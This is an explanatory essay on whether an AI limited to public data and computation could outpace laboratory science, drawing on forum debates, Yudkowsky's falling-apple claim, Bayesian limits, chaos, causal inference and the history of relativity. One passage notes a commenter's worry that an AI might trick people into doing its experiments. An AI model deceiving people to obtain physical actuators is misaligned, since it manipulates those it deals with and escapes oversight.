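# Could an AI that only has the internet advance science faster than people who run experiments?

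## What exactly is being asked?

AI forecasters, who try to predict how fast AI systems will improve and what will follow, disagree about whether an AI could advance science from the public record alone. An internet-only AI can read every public text and dataset, reason about them and run computations, but it cannot cause any new measurement of the physical world. Some forecasters expect such a system to pull ahead of human science quickly, because existing papers contain many connections that people haven't made. Others think that new knowledge of nature comes from measuring it, and that using an AI doesn't make a furnace or a cell culture run faster.

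A short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum contains most of the dispute. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) had argued that an AI able to do science at all would very soon do it far better than people, with probably catastrophic results. A follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), specified an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people do. A reader asked what he called a possibly naive question, which was whether the need for physical experiments would hold such a system back. It might propose thousands of high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at comparatively warm temperatures. But to discover one that works, somebody has to make the material and measure it, on equipment that people operate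 and that wears out.

Bensinger replied that an AI could also read published papers and draw inferences that humans had missed. He expected existing data to contain a great deal of useful knowledge, but conceded that a lack of experiments might slow an AI down somewhat. He estimated the delay at "some number of months" and gave no calculation.

The reader came round a little and offered AlphaFold as a case in Bensinger's favour. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, learned from structures that laboratories had already solved. A commenter then objected that somebody still has to run an experiment to check whether a prediction is usable in practice. Someone replied that a sufficiently intelligent system can form accurate beliefs from evidence in general, including other people's experiments. The rejoinder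 was that every new theory needs specific data that could refute it, and old data often won't provide this. If old data were usually enough, scientists could stop experimenting and re-analyse the literature instead.

### The step that is missing

Research in an experimental science is a cycle. A chemist looking for a new superconductor reads published work, proposes a compound, designs a recipe and a way to measure the product, tests it by making and cooling a sample, and analyses the measurements. The next step is validation, which means finding out whether the idea is true. Here the chemist has to show that the resistance really vanishes, that the sample expels magnetic fields, and that another group can make it too. Usually the idea fails, and the chemist uses the result to make the next proposal.

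An internet-only AI can do all of this except the physical test. It can analyse curves if somebody else has measured and posted them. Validation is less clear-cut because it can mean proof, computation, experiment or observation. A theorem can be proved without an experiment. A claim about compounds that chemists already know may be checkable against measurements in a public database. A compound that nobody has made has no measurements to look up, and a calculation may or may not be good enough to replace them.

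Without the test, the system also loses a source of learning. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reviews research on human expertise and reports that people who practise without feedback may keep repeating their mistakes, which is why experienced people in some professions are hardly better than novices. He cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that puts weather forecasters and chess masters among the good performers, and clinical psychologists and stockbrokers among the bad. It is unclear how far this applies to software. A system with access to the literature can practise guessing the results of old experiments and then look up the answers, which gives it some feedback, but only on questions that people have already thought to ask.

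### Reading, computing and ordering

People who argue about this often have different kinds of AI in mind. The most restricted kind only reads and reasons, and Bensinger's first reply to the superconductor question requires only that kind.

Another version of the AI can also compute and simulate. It can rerun the statistics of a clinical trial from the posted data, or calculate the properties of a crystal that nobody has grown. Scientists call such work in silico, meaning that it is done entirely by computation. How much this adds depends on whether the rules governing the simulated system are known. Bensinger cites the game of Go, where programs went within about a year from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best players in the world, and he expects scientific AI to overtake people similarly. But a program can play a game of Go to the end and count the points, so the simulation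 itself validates the result. Bensinger also points out that the Go program AlphaGo considers only board positions, while science is about states of the physical universe. The comparison probably holds less well for superconductors than for mathematics.

A small example in *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, by the pseudonymous author chaotropy, gives some idea of what computation can and cannot recover. It uses public film data of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Chaotropy fitted the standard equations of motion to sixteen filmed runs, then forecast five others from a measured starting position. The forecasts typically stayed close to the real pendulum for 0.91 seconds. Chaotropy then compared two runs of the equations whose starting positions differed by no more than the camera's tracking error, and these stayed together for 1.40 seconds.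 The gap of about half a second came from imperfections in the equations, which a better reasoner might correct. Forecasting beyond 1.40 seconds would require a better camera.

This is one person's analysis, and it assumes that the camera's errors are random from frame to frame. A double pendulum is also about as chaotic as a tabletop object gets, and most chemistry does not consist of forecasting one chaotic trajectory. Still, the whole dispute depends on the distinction between what better thinking could recover and what only a better measurement could supply.

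An AI with ordinary internet access could ask or pay other people to run experiments, since anyone with email and a bank account can order chemicals or hire a contract laboratory. One commenter in the forum thread worried that an AI might trick people into doing its experiments. Bensinger adds in a follow-up that humans who do physical work for an AI are its actuators, the parts through which it acts on the world. A system that can order experiments, by email or through an automated laboratory, in effect has a laboratory, so the definition of an internet-only AI has to exclude it along with systems that have robot arms. The definition covers systems that only read, reason and compute.

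### Faster at what, and than whom?

"Faster" could mean proposing more ideas, validating more claims, or producing more technologies that people can use in a given time. The same system can score very differently on each measure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI lists 10,000 candidate superconductors in an afternoon, that only one of them works, and that a laboratory can make and test five a week. The AI has proposed more ideas than the laboratory, but it has no validated claims yet, and the laboratory would need more than 38 years to test the whole list. If the AI also ranks its candidates using evidence from old papers, and puts the working one in the top twenty, the laboratory will find it within four weeks. The ranking could save decades of testing, but the laboratory still has to run experiments to find out which of the twenty works. A working compound is still not a technology,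 because it may be too brittle to make into wire or too expensive to make at all.

The forum thread's disagreement over AlphaFold seems much easier to resolve if we separate whether a prediction is correct, whether there is good reason to believe it, and whether it is useful. The reader was impressed that a system could get correct protein shapes out of existing data, while the commenter who objected was asking whether those shapes were useful. A drug can still fail even if the predicted shape it is based on is correct and there was good reason to believe it.

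The contents of the library also matter. A frozen library has everything up to a fixed date, while a growing one adds papers and data as people publish them. Bensinger refers to existing data, which suggests a frozen library. A system with a live connection would have a growing one, but it would still depend on other people's experiments. It might interpret a new dataset better than the group that posted it and reach the conclusion first, but it can't get ahead of them on a question whose answer depends on the next dataset.

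Weather forecasting is chaotropy's example of this dependence. Machine-learning models now match or beat the older equation-based forecasts. They learned from a historical archive, but in daily use they start from measurements that weather services have just taken. The author adds that any recorded state starts to go out of date as soon as someone writes it down. That is true of the atmosphere, but much of physics and chemistry consists of facts that don't change, such as the melting point of lead, and these stay correct in a library that is never updated.

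Outside mathematics, a fixed body of data can support only so many conclusions about the world. An AI limited to such data might draw conclusions quickly for a year and then slow down as it used up the easier ones, while laboratories kept adding new data. It could therefore outpace them over one year but fall behind over twenty, so a claim that it would outpace them needs to specify a period.

The choice of comparison group can decide the answer. Whether an internet-only AI could advance science faster than laboratories without AI is an open question. It is nearly impossible by definition for it to outpace laboratories that use the same AI, because they can run the same system on the same sources and also do experiments. The internet-only system could come out ahead only through some difference in money, computing power or permission. In that comparison, the remaining question is how much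 progress would be lost without experiments. The reader who asked about superconductors was comparing an AI with unaided humans, as most of the early arguments do, but working scientists now use AI themselves, so that comparison is increasingly out of date.

### A thousand fast scientists, and "thinkism"

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a well-known early statement of the hopeful intuition in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that technological progress speeds up exponentially, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He then asked what a thousand scientists could do if each were a thousand times more intelligent than a human scientist and worked a thousand times faster. "One year would be like a millennium," he answered. Once they had made themselves a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, he wrote, an hour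 would bring a century of progress "in today's terms".

Kurzweil's figures come from speed alone. A thousandfold speed-up turns one year into a thousand years of thinking, and a millionfold speed-up turns an hour into a million hours, or about 114 years. The number of scientists and their intelligence don't affect either figure. Kurzweil in effect treats thinking time as progress, which is fair only if thinking is all the work there is. The passage doesn't mention a laboratory, but it doesn't confine the scientists to a library either, and the first thing he expects from them is technology for making themselves more intelligent.

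The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked this idea in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing in February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the literature and thinking about it, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, he wrote, but people still have to check them against real cells and bodies, which are slower. He concluded that an intelligence that never experiments or builds prototypes can have "thoughts but not results".

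Kelly makes two objections with different consequences. The first is that the data do not exist; for example, biologists have not yet measured enough to explain ageing. If so, laboratories could collect the missing data and an internet-only AI could not. The second is that experiments on living things take calendar time. That is true, but it slows human laboratories just as much, so it is no reason to think they would advance science faster. If anything, it helps the AI, which can keep working through old data while laboratories wait for results.

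Kelly is also arguing against an AI that is not quite internet-only, because it can order physical work. In the scenario he quotes, it solves protein folding in a few hours, emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that synthesise proteins, and receives the parts of a nanodevice by courier two days later. He allows that a super-AI would speed science up, perhaps significantly. He denies that the results would be instant, but a forecaster who expects a delay of months does not expect instant results either.

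People still raise this objection. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* puts it to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has himself listed limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the time mice need to reproduce and the lifetime it can take for people to fall ill.

Sotala agrees with the sceptics that prediction has limits, because small errors grow and measurements are always too few, but he adds that this doesn't mean humans are anywhere near those limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky evidently thinks we are very far from them, since he imagines a superintelligence that would already be considering general relativity by the third frame of a film of a falling apple. How much more could be learned from existing data is a factual question, and neither Kelly in 2008 nor Bensinger in 2023 offered a measurement of it.

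## How much can be inferred, in principle, from data that already exist?

Probability theory answers part of the question that Kelly and Bensinger left open. It sets a maximum on what any reader, however clever, could conclude from a given set of data, though it cannot be used to count the discoveries still to be made from old papers. The best-known argument that this maximum is far above what humans achieve is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for decades about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

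The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to jump in brightness, one every second, and people read the pattern of brighter and dimmer as a binary message. In a month and a half they collect 4,194,304 bits. The bits form a grid, and some physicists come to think it is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More grids arrive at ten-year intervals. To check their theories, the physicists show only the first 32 rows of a grid to people who haven't seen the rest, and score those people's models on the other 224. The third grid forces a major revision because it contains information about acceleration. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

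Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. The AI might still consider Newton's mechanics more likely, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the AI would believe relativity or have good reason to.

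The humans in the story also end up doing more than reading. They get onto the aliens' internet, read a handful of physics papers and learn far more from the experiments in them than the aliens had. But to build anything, they have to send orders to alien laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the vials.

### Odds and short programs

"Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how far evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest when it compares two hypotheses:

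odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable one hypothesis makes the observed data than its rival does. In video shot at thirty frames a second, a falling apple moves about 11 millimetres further in each interval between frames than in the one before. Detecting the acceleration takes at least three frames, because two frames contain only one interval. Suppose the camera locates the apple with a random error of about a millimetre, and the AI compares the hypothesis that the apple falls at a constant speed with the hypothesis that it accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. An observed difference of 11 millimetres is about 20,000 times more probable if the apple accelerates than if its speed is constant. After a tenth of a second of video, an AI that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against acceleration would have odds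 of 20 to 1 in favour.

The rule doesn't supply the odds that a hypothesis has before the evidence is considered. Solomonoff induction, proposed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, sets those odds for every hypothesis at once. It treats a hypothesis as a computer program whose output is the data. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The reasoner discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and uses the weights of the rest to make predictions. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling whether a program that has produced no output ever will. Yudkowsky uses it as a theoretical upper limit on how much can be inferred from data.

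Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, one new bit of data can remove at most half of the remaining probability. His claim looks plausible even under that limit because the laws of physics are short. A commenter in a later discussion reported that Yudkowsky puts them at about 500 bits, roughly a sixty-letter line of text. At the maximum rate, 500 well-chosen bits could pick out a single program from all those of that length. A two-megabyte picture file contains 16 million bits, about 30,000 times as many.

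Yudkowsky's other two limits show that "well-chosen" is a strong condition. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity conveys nothing about it. For example, most of the bits in a picture of an apple are about the apple's skin.

### The apple and the webcam

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, took the passage apart in 2023. titotal reads it as a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky wrote, namely that three frames would give Newtonian gravity a high probability, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. titotal's reason is that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's law without having deduced it. This partly misses Yudkowsky's literal words. It is the more useful question all the same, since people who cite the apple usually want to know what a superintelligence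 could find out and then use.

A video of a falling apple contains very little information about general relativity. At the Earth's surface, the theory changes the strength of gravity by about 7 parts in 10 billion compared with Newton's law. Suppose each measurement of the apple's acceleration has a random error of 1 in 1,000, which would be very good for a webcam. Averaging N independent measurements divides the error by the square root of N, so reducing it to 7 in 10 billion, a factor of about 1.4 million, would take about 2 trillion measurements. At one measurement per frame, a webcam would need more than 2,000 years, and even then the effect would only be as large as the remaining random error. Errors that are the same every time, such as those from a slight distortion in the lens, would not average out.

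Even 2,000 years of video would not help, because the AI has to estimate g, the acceleration of a falling object, from the same apple. Newton's theory can fit the result with a change to the tenth digit of g. A further effect depends on the apple's speed, so re-estimating g can't hide it, but after a fall of one metre it is about 2 parts in 10^16, and an apple in an accelerating rocket would show it too.

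In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio between Newton and Einstein after three frames differs from 1 by a few billionths at most, so the odds are almost unchanged from their starting value, which depends on program length. If the shortest program for relativity is 20 bits longer than the one for Newton's law, the odds against relativity are about a million to one. If it is 100 bits longer, they are about 10^30 to one. In either case, a procedure that considers every program has relativity "under consideration" before it sees the first frame. Yudkowsky's claim, taken literally, is therefore probably true of an ideal reasoner, though the video of the apple contributes very little.

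titotal argues that the frames wouldn't even establish Newton's law, under which all masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is two or three trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls, in 1798, but he used a ball of about 160 kilograms, a purpose-built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Nobody films that by accident.

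Newton's explanation would also look extravagant to a viewer who had never heard of planets, because it requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple, somewhere below the edge of the picture.

### Light, texture and the length of a theory

The comments on titotal's post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, contain better defences of Yudkowsky than his own passage does. Several concern light, because a picture records much more than the fall. Shadows show where the light comes from, water drops bend it, and colour depends on how matter absorbs it. One commenter thought the problem would become much easier with the apple's spectrum, the intensity of its light at each wavelength. Light is also a more promising starting point than the fall, since relativity grew out of the study of electromagnetism.

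titotal answered that a webcam doesn't record a spectrum. It records three totals, one each through a red, a green and a blue filter, and nobody can rebuild a whole spectrum from three numbers. The commenter agreed that this made the problem substantially harder. titotal in turn allowed that a spectrograph, an instrument that does separate the wavelengths, might lead an AI to guess that light comes in discrete packets. Both of them ended up treating the choice of instrument as decisive. As titotal puts it in the post, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more of use than a Game Boy camera.

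Another commenter argued that relativity's starting odds needn't be worse than those of Newton's law. The central equation of general relativity fits on one short line, and a reasoner who had spent lifetimes on the geometry of curved spaces might find it no more elaborate than Newton's. titotal replied that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. The commenter pointed out that ease of computing doesn't count, because Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length, not its running time. titotal then conceded that relativity could be the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electricity, though not for an AI with three pictures. This concession matters for an internet-only AI because it has all of that physics and much more.

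Short programs are indeed few, but a Solomonoff program has to output the pixels, so the whole program must describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the law of gravity. One commenter thought that describing the camera and scene would take much more length than the laws, so an ideal reasoner with only a few frames might prefer false laws that made the pixels easier to generate. Another guessed that a megabyte would cover the description and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to work from. Nobody in the thread did the calculation.

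Another commenter doubted that a purely Newtonian world could contain apples at all, since chemistry depends on physics beyond Newton's. Anticipating this objection, titotal had used computer graphics for both pictures in the post, one of an apple and one of grass. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that confidently deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about how they were made.

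### Theories that fit the same data

An internet-only AI can look up general relativity, so it doesn't need to infer it from the apple video. But on questions nobody has answered yet, it would still face the main difficulty with that inference, which is underdetermination, where the available data fit several incompatible theories equally well. titotal lists some alternatives to Newton's theory of gravity that match the video: the camera is in a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or objects simply speed up unless something stops them. Each makes the frames equally probable, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1, and even a trillion more frames of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

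Measuring gravity at two heights would easily distinguish some of these theories. Gravity three kilometres up in a balloon is about 0.1 per cent weaker than on the ground if masses attract each other as Newton thought, but equally strong if the ground exerts the same force at every height. With the same error of 1 in 1,000 per measurement, a hundred measurements at each height would show the difference clearly. For that question, a balloon trip would be more useful than 2,000 years of webcam footage.

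In *That Alien Message*, years of analysis by nearly the entire brainpower of the planet leave two possible theories of the first grid: the five-dimensional space, and a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid, which take about two minutes to arrive, settle which is right.

How much this restricts an internet-only AI depends on what other people have already measured. Surveyors have published measurements of gravity at many heights, so the AI could reject the constant-force theory in an afternoon. It could also notice that two datasets from unrelated fields together exclude a theory that either alone would permit. Where no published measurement distinguishes between two theories, it can still favor the simpler one. Einstein's admirers will say that this preference has a good record, and people who believe in Solomonoff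 induction will say that it is justified. But the strength of the preference depends on the reasoner's prior probabilities, and a reasoner with different priors can favor the other theory after seeing the same record.

### What causes what

Passive records are especially weak evidence about causes. Suppose a database records which of 1,000 mice have an inflamed gut and which carry a certain bacterium.

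| | Bacterium present | Bacterium absent |
|---|---|---|
| Inflamed | 400 | 100 |
| Not inflamed | 100 | 400 |

One possible explanation is that half the mice pick up the bacterium, and it raises their risk of inflammation from 20 to 80 per cent. Another is that half the mice develop inflammation first, and it raises the chance that the bacterium settles in the gut from 20 to 80 per cent. Both explanations predict exactly this table, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however many mice are observed.

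Now suppose somebody raises 100 mice without the bacterium. About 20 should become inflamed if the bacterium causes inflammation, and about 50 if inflammation lets the bacterium in. A count of 20 would favour the first explanation over the second by more than 200 million to one. A count of 50 would also fit a third explanation, that a poor diet both causes inflammation and lets the bacterium in, so somebody would then have to change the diet to tell the two remaining explanations apart.

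The standard reply is that natural genetic differences can sometimes take the place of an experiment. Suppose that some mice carry a gene that makes it easier for the bacterium to colonize them, and that the gene does nothing else. If the bacterium causes inflammation, mice with the gene will be inflamed more often. If the causation runs the other way, they won't be. An AI that found the right gene in a public database could therefore work out which causes which without a new experiment. This requires that somebody has recorded the genes of these animals and that the gene really does nothing else, which is often the harder condition to check.

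Such natural experiments have settled important questions. In London in 1854, two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets, and one of them had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. The physician John Snow found about eight times as many cholera deaths per house among customers of the company that hadn't moved its intake. The deaths were already on record, but the records didn't show which company supplied which house. Snow and an assistant went from door to door to find out, and where residents didn't know, he tested the water for salt. An AI restricted to the records of 1854 could have thought of the comparison, but it would have lacked the data on water suppliers needed to make it.

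The published literature also contains the results of a vast number of deliberate experiments, and an internet-only AI can use all of them. They give it much better information about causes than passive observation, such as webcam footage, would. But it is limited to interventions that people have already made for their own reasons.

### Chaos and the cost of computing

A reasoner that has the right theory and knows the right causes may still be unable to predict what happens next. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argue that this limits what any intelligence can predict. If an error doubles at every step, predicting ten more steps requires measuring the starting point about a thousand times more accurately, and the ten steps after that require another factor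 of a thousand.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 centimetres wide. Suppose two possible paths of the ball are a tiny distance d apart when they reach a disk. Because the disk is curved, the paths leave it at angles that differ by at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least 2L/R, or five, times as far apart as before. Twelve bounces multiply the distance by 5^12, or about 244 million. An uncertainty the width of an atom then becomes 2.4 centimetres, enough for one path to hit the middle of a disk that the other misses. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from preparing the ball more precisely than that, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the game beyond a dozen bounces.

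This rules out long forecasts, but not discoveries. For example, the fivefold growth is a lasting fact about the table, and Heninger found it by geometry alone. Heninger and Johnson add that people can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion even when they can't predict the motion itself. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, and forecasters then do better with the historical averages for the place. Statistical predictions also fail if the statistics drift unpredictably or if the system can settle into several different patterns.

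A reply entitled *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that humans plan in the same chaotic world, so an argument that chaos makes effective planning impossible would rule out effective human planning too. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities in nature, and the reply argues that there is no principled reason to think so. It also suggests controlling chaotic systems instead of predicting them. For example, fast vibration can hold a double pendulum upright.

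Control is a good way for an AI with machinery to deal with chaos, but an AI that only has the internet can't physically intervene in a system. In a forum discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter observed that anyone who knows a chaotic system well can steer it with very weak pushes, and another added that this works only with ongoing intervention. According to AI Impacts, the pushes have to come faster than the errors grow.

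Limits on computing time can prevent prediction even when nothing about a system is uncertain. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can avoid the minimum amount of computing needed to find out what they will do. If he is right, running an experiment on such a system may be faster than calculating the result from a perfect theory.

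### Do the known laws make experiments unnecessary?

One argument would make most of these difficulties irrelevant. Physicists' best laws are short enough to fit on a postcard. According to this argument, people needed experiments to find those laws, but chemistry and biology follow from them by calculation, so further experiments would only save computing time.

Computing time is a serious limit. The Schrödinger equation for a molecule is short, but its solution has to cover every possible combination of electron positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the elements in table salt, have 28 electrons in total. On a coarse grid of ten points in each of three directions, a full description of them needs 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead. These are often very good, but chemists learn how good by comparing them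 with measurements.

The laws of physics describe how things change from a given starting point, but they don't supply the starting point. Someone who knew only these laws could not work out that mice exist, even with unlimited computing. The human genome is about three billion letters long, or six billion bits, and much of it records accidents of evolution. The laws, at 500 bits, are about a ten-millionth of that size. Anyone can download a human genome, so an internet-only AI has that starting point. It doesn't have data on the impurities in a particular block of silicon or the mutations in a tumour that nobody has sequenced. If nothing in the public record correlates with those facts, Yudkowsky's own limit applies, and no amount of computing will recover them.

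Proponents of the postcard argument also make a more modest claim that is much easier to believe. They say a superintelligence would find shortcuts instead of simulating every atom, and would need far fewer experiments than humans do. Suppose the public record leaves a million explanations of a disease equally probable. A researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 500,000 experiments on average. A yes-or-no result can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, so even a perfect reasoner needs about 20 experiments, each designed so that half of the surviving explanations predict a yes. An internet-only AI might be able to design those experiments, but until somebody runs them, it has no reason to prefer any one explanation over the others.

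## Could the great theories have been found from what was already written down?

General relativity is the best historical evidence for the view that an AI could make a lot of progress from published work alone. Albert Einstein did no experiments to find it. He reasoned about other people's published results on and off for eight years, and in November 1915 he wrote down the equations that physicists still use. An AI with the same publications might have found the theory too, and presumably faster. But those publications didn't contain all of the theory, and most physicists weren't convinced until astronomers had travelled to the tropics to photograph an eclipse.

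### What Einstein could look up

Mass appears twice in Newton's physics, as a measure of how hard an object is to accelerate and of how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's theory doesn't explain why the two masses should be equal, but they are, which is why a hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Newton confirmed the equality to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one part in ten million, and the physicist Loránd Eötvös to one part in a billion.

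A reader could also have found, without any instrument, that two published theories contradict each other. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, nothing can travel faster than light. Under Newton's law of gravity, the pull between the Sun and the Earth depends on the distance between them at that moment. The physicist Adam Brown explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Brown* that if somebody jiggled the Sun, the force on the Earth would change at once under Newton's law, not after the eight minutes light takes to get here. At least one of the two theories must therefore be wrong.

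Special relativity itself began as one of two explanations of the same data. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that moving objects shrink just enough to cancel the expected signal. Einstein's explanation had no ether, and the Michelson-Morley result fit both.

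Newton's theory of gravity had one well-known anomaly. Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves around the orbit slightly faster than the theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the discrepancy takes some three million years to add up to a full turn. The written record also included the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had begun in 1854 and few physicists had studied.

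### What he worked out for himself

In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no weight. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle. A beam of light crossing a lift that is accelerating upward hits the far wall slightly lower than it started, because the lift speeds up while the light crosses. If the principle holds, gravity must bend light too.

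Turning this into equations took Einstein until 1915, partly because a mistake delayed him by about two years. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, found the right measure of curvature in Riemann's work and came very close to the final equations in 1913. He and Einstein then wrongly concluded that these equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and steady, and replaced them with a much worse set. Einstein returned to the earlier approach in 1915 and presented four papers in four weeks.

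Catching that error required no new measurement. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a present-day language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but doubts it could have come up with them. Newton's theory fitted almost all observations, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little error to reduce, and might have explained Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet. Einstein got his principle by imagining what falling feels like, a step Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of taking.

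Zahavy argues this from history and philosophy and reports no experiment. He also accepts that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light. As a remedy, he proposes a simulated world in which an AI can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of a lift. An internet-only AI can run simulations, so even if Zahavy is right about language models, they could get what they lack without a laboratory.

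Shalyt, Regev and colleagues raise a similar doubt in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026). They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list examples by humans and by AI, but for frameworks, the category that includes general relativity, the AI entry is a question mark. They think the field is moving away from such discoveries, because its best-known recent successes are programs that predict protein shapes or weather accurately without supplying a theory.

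### What the library could not settle

On 18 November 1915, a week before he had the final equations, Einstein showed that his theory gave the right figure for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls this a postdiction because astronomers had known the figure for decades. It still considers the result a very good postdiction because Einstein adjusted nothing to get it.

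Relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit should have persuaded a reader somewhat. The main rival was Newton's theory with unseen matter near the Sun, such as the dust cloud that the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had proposed. Einstein gave the observed discrepancy as 45 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty of 5. If the dust could have caused anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds with equal probability, the observation is about seven times as probable under relativity as under Newton's theory with dust. A physicist who began with odds of 100 to 1 against relativity would have ended at about 14 to 1 against.

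The bending of starlight was a better test because nobody had measured it. For a ray that grazes the Sun, general relativity gives 1.75 arcseconds, the width of a one-euro coin seen from nearly three kilometres away. Newton's theory gives half as much if light falls like everything else, and Einstein had published roughly that smaller figure in 1911. A German expedition went to the Crimea to photograph the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned the astronomers. If they had succeeded, their photographs would probably have contradicted the version of the theory Einstein then held.

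In May 1919, British astronomers led by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed an eclipse from Brazil and from Príncipe, an island off West Africa. The plates from Príncipe gave 1.61 arcseconds, and the best ones from Brazil gave 1.98. Another telescope in Brazil gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian figure, but its images were blurred, so the astronomers set them aside. Radio telescopes have since confirmed Einstein's figure to about one part in 10,000. A reader in 1915 could have calculated both Einstein's figure and the Newtonian one, but no published measurement showed which was right.

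The formula for gravity's effect on clocks dates from 1915, but nobody could use it for satellite navigation until engineers had built atomic clocks and rockets. Clocks on navigation satellites run ahead of clocks on the ground by about 38 microseconds a day, mostly because gravity is weaker at that height. Without a correction, the error in distance would grow by about 11 kilometres a day.

Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, is now roughly where gravity was in 1915, except that physicists have no known anomaly to test their theories against, as Einstein had with Mercury's orbit. According to Science 2.0, they have built several sophisticated frameworks but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI might devise a better one, but testing it would also require data that nobody has collected.

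### Planets and particles found on paper

The discovery of Neptune is the classic success of theory. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted place.

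Astronomers in Paris had already recorded Neptune as a star on two nights in May 1795. It had moved between the two nights, so the positions disagreed, and the astronomers took this for an error. They left one observation out of the printed catalogue and marked the other as doubtful. An AI with Le Verrier's calculation and the original notebooks might have found the planet without a telescope, but the printed catalogue would have given it only one doubtful position.

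Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury. He proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan and searched for without success for decades. In both cases, a planet's orbit didn't match predictions and an extra planet was the obvious explanation, but Mercury's mismatch came from a flaw in Newton's law of gravity. Before anyone looked for the extra planets, a reader had little reason to treat the two cases differently.

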